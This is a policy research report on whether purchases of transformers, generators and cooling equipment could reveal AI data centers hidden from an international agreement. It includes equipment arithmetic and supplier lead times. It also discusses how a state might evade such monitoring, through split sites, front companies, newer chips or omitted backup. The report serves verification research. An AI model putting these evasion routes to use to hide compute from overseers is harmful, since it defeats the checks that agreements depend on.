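# Procurement of non-chip data-center infrastructure as an indicator of hidden AI compute

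## The equipment an AI data center needs besides chips

An AI data center is a group of buildings filled with computers that train and run AI systems. Proposals for limiting AI development concentrate on the specialized processors in these computers, because very few companies can make them. But the processors also need electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. The equipment that provides these comes largely from other manufacturers, with their own waiting lists and sales records. If a state were hiding a data center from an international agreement, its purchases of transformers, generators, chillers and network gear might reveal the site, perhaps before it began computing. Little research addresses this idea directly, and much of the case for or against it depends on how such a site works and the order in which its builders buy equipment.

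### What states might declare, and what they might hide

No international agreement yet requires states to declare their AI processors. Official talks between the United States and China have been less ambitious. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a proposed system for flagging AI incidents that threaten national security.

Researchers have drafted stricter agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 processor. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility open to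 inspectors. Each state would have 120 days to submit a register of the location, type and quantity of its chips, with serial numbers where available, and would then update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. The draft's definition of "AI hardware" includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, but the register covers only chips and the links between them, and the notice rule covers only chips, so neither would require a state to report an order for transformers.

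A second proposal, Plan A, appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries make a deal in 2029. Its rules cover more of the chain of ownership than the first proposal's. Chip factories, their customers and the data centers that house the chips would all register with their government and accept inspection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

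Hidden, or undeclared, compute consists of AI processors in use that their owner has not reported under an international AI agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, since one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. This distrust gives a government reason to want an agreement that others can check, and also to keep some compute hidden in reserve. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that a developer can get around essentially any limit on the inputs to AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking what the declared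 ones do.

To estimate how many chips a state could hide, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for.

Purchases of other equipment could matter most for detecting chips sold before chip tracking began. A regime that tracks every new processor from the factory would not cover these older chips, and their owner could move them into a secret building without buying more. The building would still need a power supply and a cooling plant, which someone would have to order unless the site already had both.

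This report's reference cluster is 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, drawing about 150 megawatts. xAI trained Grok 4 on about that much capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A site that large would be difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above roughly 10 megawatts when nobody is trying to conceal them. However, the two researchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if there is active concealment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could put such "dark compute" under the sea.

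### From the grid to the processor

According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a site that needs more than 100 megawatts should connect to the transmission grid rather than the local network that serves shops and houses. Transmission lines typically run at more than 100,000 volts to reduce energy losses. At the edge of the site, a large power transformer, a custom-built unit that can weigh hundreds of tons, lowers the voltage to some tens of thousands of volts. Switchgear, which consists of breakers, switches and controls, then routes electricity around the site and isolates faults so that a short circuit in one hall does not cut power to the others. Smaller transformers near each building lower the voltage again, typically to 480 volts in the United States.

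AI hardware is sensitive to power interruptions, so its power passes through a backup stage. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) converts the incoming alternating current to direct current, keeps a battery charged, and converts the current back to alternating current. If the grid fails, the battery responds within about 20 milliseconds. Generators start a few seconds later and carry the load until the grid returns. Most burn diesel, and a large site needs many. Epoch AI cites plans for 238 emergency diesel generators at one of Anthropic's Project Rainier data centers.

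Some developers generate their main electricity supply on site, usually with gas turbines or gas engines, an arrangement known as captive power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the capacity of the turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee at roughly 460 megawatts. It finds that on-site generation can bring a data center into operation a year or more sooner, at a higher cost per unit of electricity, and that most operators regard it as a temporary supply until they get a grid connection. The builder of a hidden site might prefer it because a site with its own power plant need not apply to a grid operator, though it would need a fuel supply.

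Inside the building, power distribution units feed the racks, which are steel cabinets a little over two meters tall. Power supply units in each rack convert the current to 48 volts DC and send it to the servers through a shared metal bar. A voltage regulator beside the processor makes the final conversion to around one volt. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) covers these last steps in detail. They matter less here because the parts normally arrive with the servers and are seldom ordered separately.

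### Heat out, data across

Nearly all the electricity that enters a processor leaves it as heat. In an ordinary data center, where a rack commonly draws 10 kilowatts, fans and air conditioning can remove this heat. An Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 AI processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Epoch AI explains that air doesn't remove heat well enough at that density. Liquid coolant has to flow through metal plates attached to the processors. A coolant distribution unit, which is a pump with a heat exchanger, circulates the liquid to the racks and transfers their heat to a separate loop of water.

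The water then has to release its heat outdoors, generally through a chiller, which is an industrial-scale refrigeration machine. A water-cooled chiller transfers the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. An air-cooled chiller draws outside air across its coils and consumes far less water. Koopmanschap and Barten report that cooling towers and large water-cooled chillers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. All this equipment needs open air, and satellite analysts look for rows of it beside a building.

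Training a large model divides one calculation among thousands of processors, which constantly exchange partial results. Short copper cables can carry this data within a rack. Between racks, it goes through network switches, which receive data on one port and forward it on another. The number of ports on a switch is called its radix. No single switch has enough ports for a cluster of 100,000 processors, so engineers connect switches in layers. Switches with a higher radix reduce the number of switches and layers needed. At the data rates these clusters use, a copper cable loses its signal within a few meters, so longer links use optical fiber. Each end of the fiber has an optical transceiver, a finger-sized plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light and back. Ordinary cloud data centers also use switches and transceivers.

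Data-center builders get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already inside the AI processors they buy. These processors consume data faster than ordinary memory elsewhere on the circuit board can deliver it, so HBM uses stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. A packaging plant joins the two before the processor goes into a server. The customers for HBM are therefore chip designers such as Nvidia and the firms that package for them. An unexplained HBM order would suggest hidden chip production, and only indirectly a hidden data center. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues list HBM fabrication among the stages of chip production that inspectors would monitor.

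### The order of events

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence for building a data center. The developer first secures finance and land, negotiates power contracts and arranges for materials. It notifies the grid operator, who studies the request and agrees on a connection plan. Construction follows, then connection tests, then operation. The building typically takes 18 to 36 months, but the grid connection takes five to ten years, so developers look for power before almost anything else, and some finished data centers are still waiting to be connected.

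Some equipment can have a lead time (the time from a firm order to delivery) longer than construction, so a developer who wants to finish on time has to order it before breaking ground. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average wait in North America at more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic, with some buyers waiting five. Industry analysts told the researchers that the wait for gas turbines of roughly 50 megawatts or more had grown to between two and three years, or longer.

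Processors typically arrive at the end of construction. Computing equipment, including processors, makes up about 80 percent of capital spending on a current data center. The rest goes to construction, electrical and cooling equipment, and generators, and builders commit much of it before they make the most expensive purchase. This lead time is the main reason to watch infrastructure.

The gap is sometimes narrow. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, switched on its first 147 megawatts, almost exactly the load of the reference cluster, in thirteen months. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. Neither figure shows when the transformers and turbines were ordered, so the real warning time may have been longer. Still, a government in a hurry could presumably build at least as fast as a private company, especially if it controls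 the utility and can give its own project priority.

### Six tests of a good indicator

An indicator is an observable event, here a purchase, that makes it more likely that a hidden data center exists, without proving it. An indicator can miss a real site, wrongly flag an innocent one, or come too late to be useful. Six tests help separate better indicators from worse ones.

1. The project cannot do without the item. A central UPS does poorly on this count, since batteries in the individual racks can take over its job, as *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026) notes.

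2. Few innocent buyers want it. What matters is the base rate, meaning the share of all buyers who are running a hidden project before anyone considers a warning sign. Air-cooled chillers illustrate the problem, because Koopmanschap and Barten find the same machines on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices.

3. Few firms make it, so that an inspector could hope to see every maker's order book, the list of orders accepted and not yet delivered. HBM comes from only three producers by Koopmanschap and Barten's count: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

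4. The builder orders it early. A large transformer with a two-year wait needs a firm order long before the processors arrive.

5. Someone outside the project can see the order, and "outside" has to mean beyond the reach of the government doing the hiding. North American buyers import most of their large transformers, so a foreign manufacturer and a customs office will usually know of the sale.

6. The item is hard to replace or relabel. Solid-state transformers, which change voltage with power electronics, may in time displace the bulky conventional kind, and even today a builder could order a conventional one in the name of a steelworks.

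## What studies of AI verification say about watching suppliers

Researchers have written at length about how states could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement, but most of the methods they propose concern chips. This imbalance is clear in the work of Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements by the problem each policy addresses.

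Studies of AI verification divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the agreement, making sure new chips go only to monitored facilities, and finding existing unmonitored chips. A state with enough undeclared chips could break the agreement even if inspectors watched every declared site and every new chip.

To find hidden chips, the proposals rely on satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring, several kinds of intelligence gathering, whistleblowers, and checks on where AI researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten's table of these policies has no row for data-center equipment. They mention sales records in the text as a way to locate facilities, but don't specify which goods.

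### Where equipment appears in the proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments search customs records for unexplained movements of critical hardware, equipment or raw materials. If a region imported far more of some component than its declared facilities needed, the surplus would point to an undeclared facility. The paper also suggests that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transactions, and that governments compare these reports with the customs records. The wording could cover any kind of equipment, but the examples are AI chips and related hardware.

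Comparing imports with declared needs is easier for chips than for most other things in a data center. AI processors have few other uses, so an analyst can estimate how many a country's declared facilities should hold. The analyst would have to know the needs of every utility, factory and railway in the country to do the same for electrical transformers. The few extra units at a hidden site could easily be smaller than the error in that estimate.

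Wasil and colleagues also suggest that a state could evade customs analysis by making chips domestically or using older ones. The project would still need electricity and cooling, so equipment records might reveal a project that doesn't show up in chip records. But a state that builds its own transformers and chillers would leave no customs record of those either.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives sales records a larger role. Authorities would collect several years of them from chip companies, distributors, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The list does not include makers of power or cooling equipment. To monitor power supply, authorities would look for the transmission lines that a large site needs and send inspectors wherever consumption seems too high. Scher and colleagues suggest that this might mean visiting every aluminum smelter to make sure that none has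 become a data center. Authorities would also interview hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems, which would provide information from some suppliers' staff rather than from their sales records.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect states to use satellites and intelligence to follow the broad shape of one another's investments in compute and power infrastructure. This would make it harder for a state to leave a site out of its declaration. They discuss verifying the supply chain only for AI chips, including the lithography machines that chip factories use. They also point out that showing something is not happening often requires checking every way it could happen. By that standard, a manufacturer's order book with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that a state has no hidden data center, since the state may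 have bought from someone else.

### Why some researchers would rather track chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the fullest argument for focusing on chips. They see some value in looking for hidden sites but doubt that an agreement could rely mainly on finding them.

They worry most that a state could divide a training run among many small sites. Twenty data centers with 5,000 H100s each would match the reference cluster. Even if the split made training 30 percent more expensive, they argue, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. Liquid cooling might reveal such a site, but they note that some H100s are air-cooled and expect a state to hide the difference fairly easily. The state could also use unusual power sources, such as naval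 reactors. The United States Navy alone has at least 100, with electrical outputs from tens of megawatts to the low hundreds.

This argument is about finding buildings, and it applies only partly to purchases. Twenty small sites need roughly as much power and cooling equipment in total as one large site, but each order is smaller. A 6-megawatt site could probably connect to a local distribution network, so its builder could buy smaller transformers that many other customers use instead of a large custom-built one. To detect the project from its purchases, an analyst would have to notice that twenty apparently unrelated buyers were working for it.

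Scher and Thiergart add that hidden sites will need less power over time. They cite an estimate that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same computing would need about a quarter of the electricity after three years. However, a state benefits from this only if it can get new chips. If chip tracking works, its hidden stock will consist of old chips, which will draw as much power as before.

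Better algorithms are a more serious problem, because they make old chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite another estimate, that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a project that initially needed 100,000 H100s would need about 11,000 two years later. Its site would shrink from 150 megawatts to about 17, and its equipment orders would shrink too.

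They have two further reasons for preferring chips. The first is that an AI agreement regulates the work AI chips do, and most data centers do other work. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI accounted for less than 20 percent of data centers' electricity use in 2024. A search for data centers in general would therefore have covered mostly irrelevant sites, including government facilities that no state wants foreigners to inspect. AI's share has presumably risen since, but the objection is stronger for electrical equipment, because most of its buyers don't run data centers.

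The other reason is that fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could hope to watch all of them. Each other type of equipment has to be assessed separately to see whether its production is nearly as concentrated.

### What changes as hidden sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each part of enforcement works as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. They expect chip tracking and the monitoring of declared facilities to keep working, at a higher cost, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. The search for hidden capacity fails first because small facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to consider. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

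Koopmanschap and Barten's lower limit of 10 megawatts for satellite detection, which they equate with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, is based largely on one test of a program that examined satellite images. The program detected every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis can't establish the smallest detectable facility, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

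Equipment purchases probably become less informative over much the same range of cluster sizes. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling units resemble those on many commercial buildings. An analyst would learn almost nothing from an order for such units. Purchase records are therefore unlikely to reveal sites that a search missed because they were too small.

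A builder who puts a large data center in a mine can hide its cooling plant from satellites but must still buy one. Purchase records and satellite images could therefore complement each other at large sites, where a builder might evade one but not the other. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection. Combining these two would help most with concealed sites that are large enough to need substantial equipment but that satellites might still miss.

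### Weak checks can lead to stronger ones

Baker and colleagues make the most explicit reference to suppliers, including "information from data center suppliers" in a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms. In an entry of only two sentences, they suggest that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites, since a data center has many specialized components besides AI chips.

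Baker and colleagues call a mechanism supplementary if it cannot achieve any of their verification goals by itself, or if a state could clearly get around it even when inspectors use it well. Their list of supplementary mechanisms also includes satellite images and financial audits, so the label doesn't mean that a method is worthless. Their six main layers of verification are security features in chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. For these layers, they could outline a plausible defense against every form of evasion they identified.

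They do not specify which weakness puts supplier information on the list, but both seem to apply. Records from some suppliers can't prove that no hidden site exists, and a government can place orders through a company with no visible connection to AI.

But Baker and colleagues also argue that evading a weak check can expose a state to a stronger one. In their example, a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and an employee there could tell inspectors or a foreign intelligence service.

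The same reasoning applies to equipment. A state hiding a data center from a foreign manufacturer could set up a front company, give a false name for the final user, or have a domestic factory make the equipment. Each option involves more people who might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, but warn that such lists probably leave out construction workers and suppliers' employees who could also report a violation.

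Watching suppliers is less useful when a state can get what it needs through ordinary channels. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables a large underwater site needs, few enough to track individually. It also finds that a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building could receive its equipment in ordinary shipments. Monitoring specialist suppliers may therefore push a careful government toward the disguised building. Baker and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even the less exotic ways to hide a data center would probably cost more and involve more accomplices than building in the open.

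### Whether suppliers are worth the effort

The proposal closest to systematic monitoring of equipment purchases is a forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, named after the anti-money-laundering checks that banks perform. It proposes combining company registers, public tenders, trade records, building permits, grid-connection requests, job advertisements, and upgrades to electrical and cooling systems. The system would look for connections among these records, so no single one would need to be conclusive. For instance, a newly formed company might import servers while a related one upgraded the power supply to a warehouse.

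The author calls the idea very raw and took the suggested data sources from a chatbot. All of the sources are public, which seriously limits the method when the suspect is a government, because a state can keep a tender secret or exempt a military site from the usual permits. The method looks more promising for finding a company that is hiding from its own regulator.

Other recent work focuses more on chips. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines how public information could help detect AI systems that have escaped human control. A specialist in geographic intelligence told the researchers that satellite images and announcements of chip purchases can be used to track the growth of large data centers, a source they had not considered before. No published study appears to have measured how often equipment orders would reveal a hidden site, or how many false leads they would produce.

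One argument for watching suppliers is that equipment purchases could help show where chips are, which chip sales often don't. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 78 percent of frontier AI chips to their owners but only 15 percent to specific facilities. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Even then, owners can move chips by truck, whereas a large transformer has to go to a prepared site and generally stays there.

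Equipment records might also help find smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A manufacturer's sales records would show the original buyer of such a chip but could miss later owners. If the final owner put the chips in a new building, purchases for that building would offer another chance to detect them. But an owner with room in an existing data center might not need to buy any equipment. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, many of which could presumably hold a few thousand extra chips.

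One argument against watching suppliers is that it takes people away from other work, since someone has to investigate each suspicious order and most will turn out to be innocent. Manufacturers may also refuse to identify their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, but warn that these could stop a verification method before its technical limits do. They also caution that although detection is the weakest part of enforcement, research on it may make less progress than research on tracking and monitoring chips.

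The usefulness of watching suppliers depends largely on what the agreement prohibits. Scher and Thiergart concede that searching for data centers may be effective if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter. The reference cluster is twice that size, and its builder would have trouble making all its purchases look ordinary. But the draft treaty's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, and a cluster that small needs no equipment that would stand out to a supplier.

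## How much equipment a hidden training cluster would need

At 150 megawatts, the reference cluster needs about 158 megavolt-amperes of transformer capacity, 42,650 tons of refrigeration and, for full backup, 50 large diesel generators. These quantities come from simple arithmetic on published power figures, since no published study gives them, and some of the inputs are uncertain. The choice of processor affects them most, because the newest processors could do the same computing with roughly a quarter of the power.

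### From one processor to 150 megawatts

Published estimates of the power needed to run 100,000 H100s range from about 130 to 150 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the H100s alone need 70 megawatts. Each server holds eight of them, along with general-purpose processors, network cards and power supplies. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that this other hardware draws about 575 watts per H100, for a total of 127.5 megawatts. That accounts for the lower estimate, which Scher and Thiergart took from the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server.

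A cluster also needs network switches, optical transceivers and storage. Patel and Nishball add about 10 percent for these, which brings the total to roughly 140 megawatts. They give a rounded total of 150 megawatts, which covers only computing equipment.

A site also needs power for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power entering the site divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a PUE of 1.14, the average for specialized AI sites in 2023, and its formula gives 145 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. But the formula bases its allowance for non-GPU hardware on the specifications of a single server, so it probably omits much of the network and storage equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data-center database, adds 14 percent for that equipment and assumes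 a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others. On those assumptions, the whole site would need 174 to 203 megawatts.

So 150 megawatts is probably low for a site filled with H100s, but it is a reasonable round number for 100,000 H100-equivalents because some of the processors would probably be newer and more efficient. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* treats 200 megawatts as a plausible high case, which would make every quantity below a third larger.

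xAI's first Colossus cluster offers a rough check. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report that it had about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200 processors, and drew about 300 megawatts. The GB200s would account for about 52 megawatts at the 125 kilowatts per rack that Nvidia gives. This leaves 124 megawatts for every 100,000 of the older chips. Either the 300 megawatts excludes cooling or the site needs less overhead than the formulas predict.

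Average consumption is lower than all these figures. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. However, the transformers have to carry the peak load. A builder could buy smaller transformers only by limiting how much power the processors draw, which would usually slow the processors somewhat.

### What 150 megawatts requires

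Manufacturers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA) rather than megawatts because a transformer also has to carry the part of an alternating current that does no useful work. The power factor is the ratio of megawatts to MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, a 150-megawatt load needs 150 ÷ 0.95, or about 158 MVA.

Two 80 MVA transformers could carry this load with almost nothing to spare, so a cautious builder would order three and keep one in reserve. Changing the power factor from 0.90 to 0.98 only lowers the requirement from 167 to 153 MVA. The site would also need about 64 smaller transformers near the buildings, assuming 2.5 MVA each. If the site drew 175 megawatts instead, it would need 184 MVA, which would take three large transformers plus one in reserve.

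Backing up the full 150 megawatts would take 50 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, plus perhaps five spares. This count is the least certain because, as Epoch AI observes, builders often match backup capacity to a site's peak load, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup.

Cooling engineers measure heat removal in tons of refrigeration. One ton is 3.517 kilowatts, the rate at which a ton of ice absorbs heat as it melts over a day. Removing 150 megawatts of heat therefore takes 150,000 ÷ 3.517, or about 42,650 tons. This figure is somewhat high if 150 megawatts is the load of the whole site, because part of the electricity runs outdoor cooling equipment and does not heat the computer halls. With a PUE of 1.2, the computing equipment would draw 125 megawatts and need about 35,500 tons.

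The number of machines depends heavily on their type. Koopmanschap and Barten put an air-cooled chiller at a few hundred tons. The reference cluster would need 107 chillers of 400 tons each. Cooling towers can be much larger. Epoch AI estimates that seven towers at one Google building in Omaha can reject 210.5 megawatts of heat. Five towers of that size would be enough for the cluster's 150 megawatts, or seven if they also had to handle the heat from the chillers' own motors. An order for seven towers could therefore indicate as much computing as an order for a hundred chillers. Tons are also easy to misread, because a "cooling tower ton" is 25 percent larger than a ton of refrigeration.

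### A cluster of 10,000

A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a tenth as much, or 15 megawatts, 15.8 MVA and 4,265 tons of refrigeration. Its builder might order two 20 MVA transformers (one as a spare), six generators and eleven air-cooled chillers.

The servers alone for 10,000 H100s would draw nearly 13 megawatts, so Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection corresponds to about 7,000 or 8,000 H100s. A satellite search could therefore find clusters slightly smaller than their estimate of 10,000 H100s.

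### Newer processors need less of everything

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could be built entirely from newer chips. Nvidia's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin processors. According to Nvidia, each can perform 17.5 quadrillion operations per second in an 8-bit number format, which trades precision for speed. An H100 can perform 1.979 quadrillion. About 11,300 Rubins would match 100,000 H100s and fit in 158 racks.

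Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, which is 2.5 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the site's other power use. At that rate the cluster would need only 28 megawatts. That is probably too low for training, because Nvidia's figure relies on MaxLPS, a package that includes software for moving unused power from one rack to another. Nvidia's example is inference, the running of finished models, and the company notes that training leaves less power to move. It says MaxLPS lets a site hold up to 40 percent more processors than it could if each ran at its highest power setting. Without that gain, the cluster would need about 40 megawatts.

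The result also depends on the number format. In a 16-bit format, a Rubin is only about four times as fast as an H100, so matching the cluster would take about 25,000 processors and 62 to 87 megawatts. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit performance because it believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers. An agreement that measured compute in H100-equivalents would have to specify the format, or states could disagree by a factor of two about how much compute they had declared.

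At 40 megawatts, the site needs 42 MVA of transformers, 14 generators and 11,400 tons of cooling. It might need fewer chillers than this tonnage implies, because Rubin racks accept cooling water at 45°C, and outside air can often cool water to that temperature without refrigeration. Nvidia still expects sites to need chillers in hot weather and as a safeguard. In a cold country, a builder willing to slow the processors on the hottest days could perhaps buy very few chillers.

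An analyst who doesn't know which chips a state has could misjudge the size of its hidden cluster by a factor of five, even with a perfect record of its electrical equipment. For example, 158 MVA of transformers could supply either 100,000 H100s or a set of Rubins equivalent to between 375,000 and 530,000 H100s.

### Leaving out the backup

Commercial data centers buy generators because their customers expect them to keep running, but a hidden training cluster has no customers. Operators regularly save a training run's progress so that they can resume after a fault. In Patel and Nishball's example, a cluster of 100,000 processors saves its state every 100 steps, and each step takes two seconds. A failure would destroy a little over three minutes of work, although restarting the cluster would take longer. The saved copy has to be in flash storage to survive a power cut, since ordinary memory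 loses its contents.

The builder could therefore order only a few generators instead of 50, enough to keep pumps and controls running during a shutdown. On a reliable grid, the cluster would occasionally lose hours of training. Generator orders are useful evidence of a hidden cluster, but a lack of orders is only weak evidence against one.

Leaving out the spare transformer would be riskier than leaving out the generators. If a site had two 80 MVA transformers and no spare, one failure would cut it to about half power, and a replacement would take a long time to arrive. A builder who wanted to limit suspicious purchases would therefore probably give up the generators first.

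### Splitting the cluster among ten sites

Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would need 150 megawatts in total, the same as one site with 100,000. Developers have already trained models across several locations, and Scher and Thiergart cite Google's Gemini Ultra as an example. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first, but a government trying to hide a cluster has a reason to split it up.

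Splitting the cluster across sites increases the total purchase because each site needs its own spare capacity. Ten sites with two 20 MVA transformers each would have 400 MVA installed and 60 generators, compared with 240 MVA and 55 generators at the single site. An analyst who managed to link the ten buyers would therefore have more equipment to find.

Using newer chips and splitting the cluster have a much larger effect together. The quantities below exclude spares and assume that the Rubins run 8-bit training at their highest power setting.

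| Site | Power | Transformer capacity | 3 MW generators for full backup | Refrigeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at one site | 150 MW | 158 MVA | 50 | 42,650 tons |
| One of ten sites with 10,000 H100s | 15 MW | 15.8 MVA | 5 | 4,265 tons |
| 11,300 Rubins at one site | 40 MW | 42 MVA | 14 | 11,400 tons |
| One of ten sites with 1,130 Rubins | 4 MW | 4.2 MVA | 2 | 1,140 tons |

A site in the last row needs two generators and three air-cooled chillers, which would not be unusual for a hospital. Ten such sites would match the computing capacity of the reference cluster.

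### Why a fixed threshold stops working

Suppose an agreement required suppliers to report any site that ordered at least 100 MVA of transformers. The reference cluster, at 158 MVA, would be well above the limit. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that leading clusters' computing performance per watt, including site overheads, improved by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a new cluster with the same computing performance would need 118 MVA after one year, 88 MVA after two and 37 MVA after five, so suppliers would not have to report it from the second year on. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a slightly faster rate for the processors alone.

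A secret project that had to compete with unrestricted rivals would need more equipment each year, even as its chips improved. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A project hiding from an agreement that had stopped its rivals' growth would not have to keep up with that pace.

Regulators could lower the threshold by about 25 percent a year to keep pace with more efficient chips, but each reduction would cover more factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers. If chip tracking kept new processors out of hidden projects, regulators could instead base a permanent threshold on the most efficient chips sold before the agreement. If those were Rubins, the threshold would be about 42 MVA for a cluster at a single site, or about 4 MVA to catch the same cluster split across ten sites.

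## Power transformers and switchgear: suppliers, waiting times and ordinary demand

Buyers in the United States often wait one to three years for a large power transformer, long enough for an order to give early warning of a hidden data center. But US demand is roughly 26,000 power transformers a year and the reference cluster needs only three, so its order could be hard to notice. In China, the wait is shorter and the manufacturers are domestic, so foreigners might never see the order.

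### The source of the two-year figure

Articles about the shortage usually quote average waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise a power plant's output to transmission voltage. Both figures come from a survey of the American market by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives 143 weeks for step-up units, while POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reported 144. Both averages had fallen since the previous quarter, from 138 and 148 weeks.

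A year later, sources still reported these numbers as current. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gave them in August 2026 as what buyers "now" face. *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*, by the Chinese financial journalist 赵, called them a record high, although waiting times had just eased. The same article gives the normal wait before the pandemic as 12 to 16 weeks, probably a slip for months. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024.

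Newer estimates vary more than the repeated figure suggests. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), published in May, puts waits at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the chief executive of Hitachi Energy mentions waits of up to 40 months, and pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts for waits of up to four years. Both are upper limits, so they don't contradict Rystad's estimates. Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 years in November 2026, but this may come from the old survey, since 128 weeks is also about 2.5 years.

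Wood Mackenzie groups its waiting times by type of transformer, not by size, and utilities install much larger units than the 80 MVA ones in the reference cluster. So its average can't show how long a buyer would wait for an 80 MVA unit. A wait of one to two and a half years seems a fair guess for an American buyer.

Patrick Tarver, a broker who buys from factories in several countries, told POWER Magazine that there is no shortage. Tarver offers delivery within 12 to 14 months of the customer approving the engineering drawings, at any voltage, and blames the delays on utilities that buy only from approved vendors. Tarver has a commercial interest in saying this, and POWER Magazine notes that the claim is hard to check. Still, a government in a hurry could ignore a utility's vendor list, so its wait might be closer to Tarver's figure than to the survey's. Ordering through a broker would also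 put one more company between the manufacturer and the real user.

### Why each unit takes so long

Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, explains that manufacturers have to engineer, test and certify each large transformer individually. The core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which wastes little energy as its magnetic field reverses. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of this steel. Workers wind copper conductors to fit around the core. Wood Mackenzie reports that suitable copper wire and technical labor are scarce.

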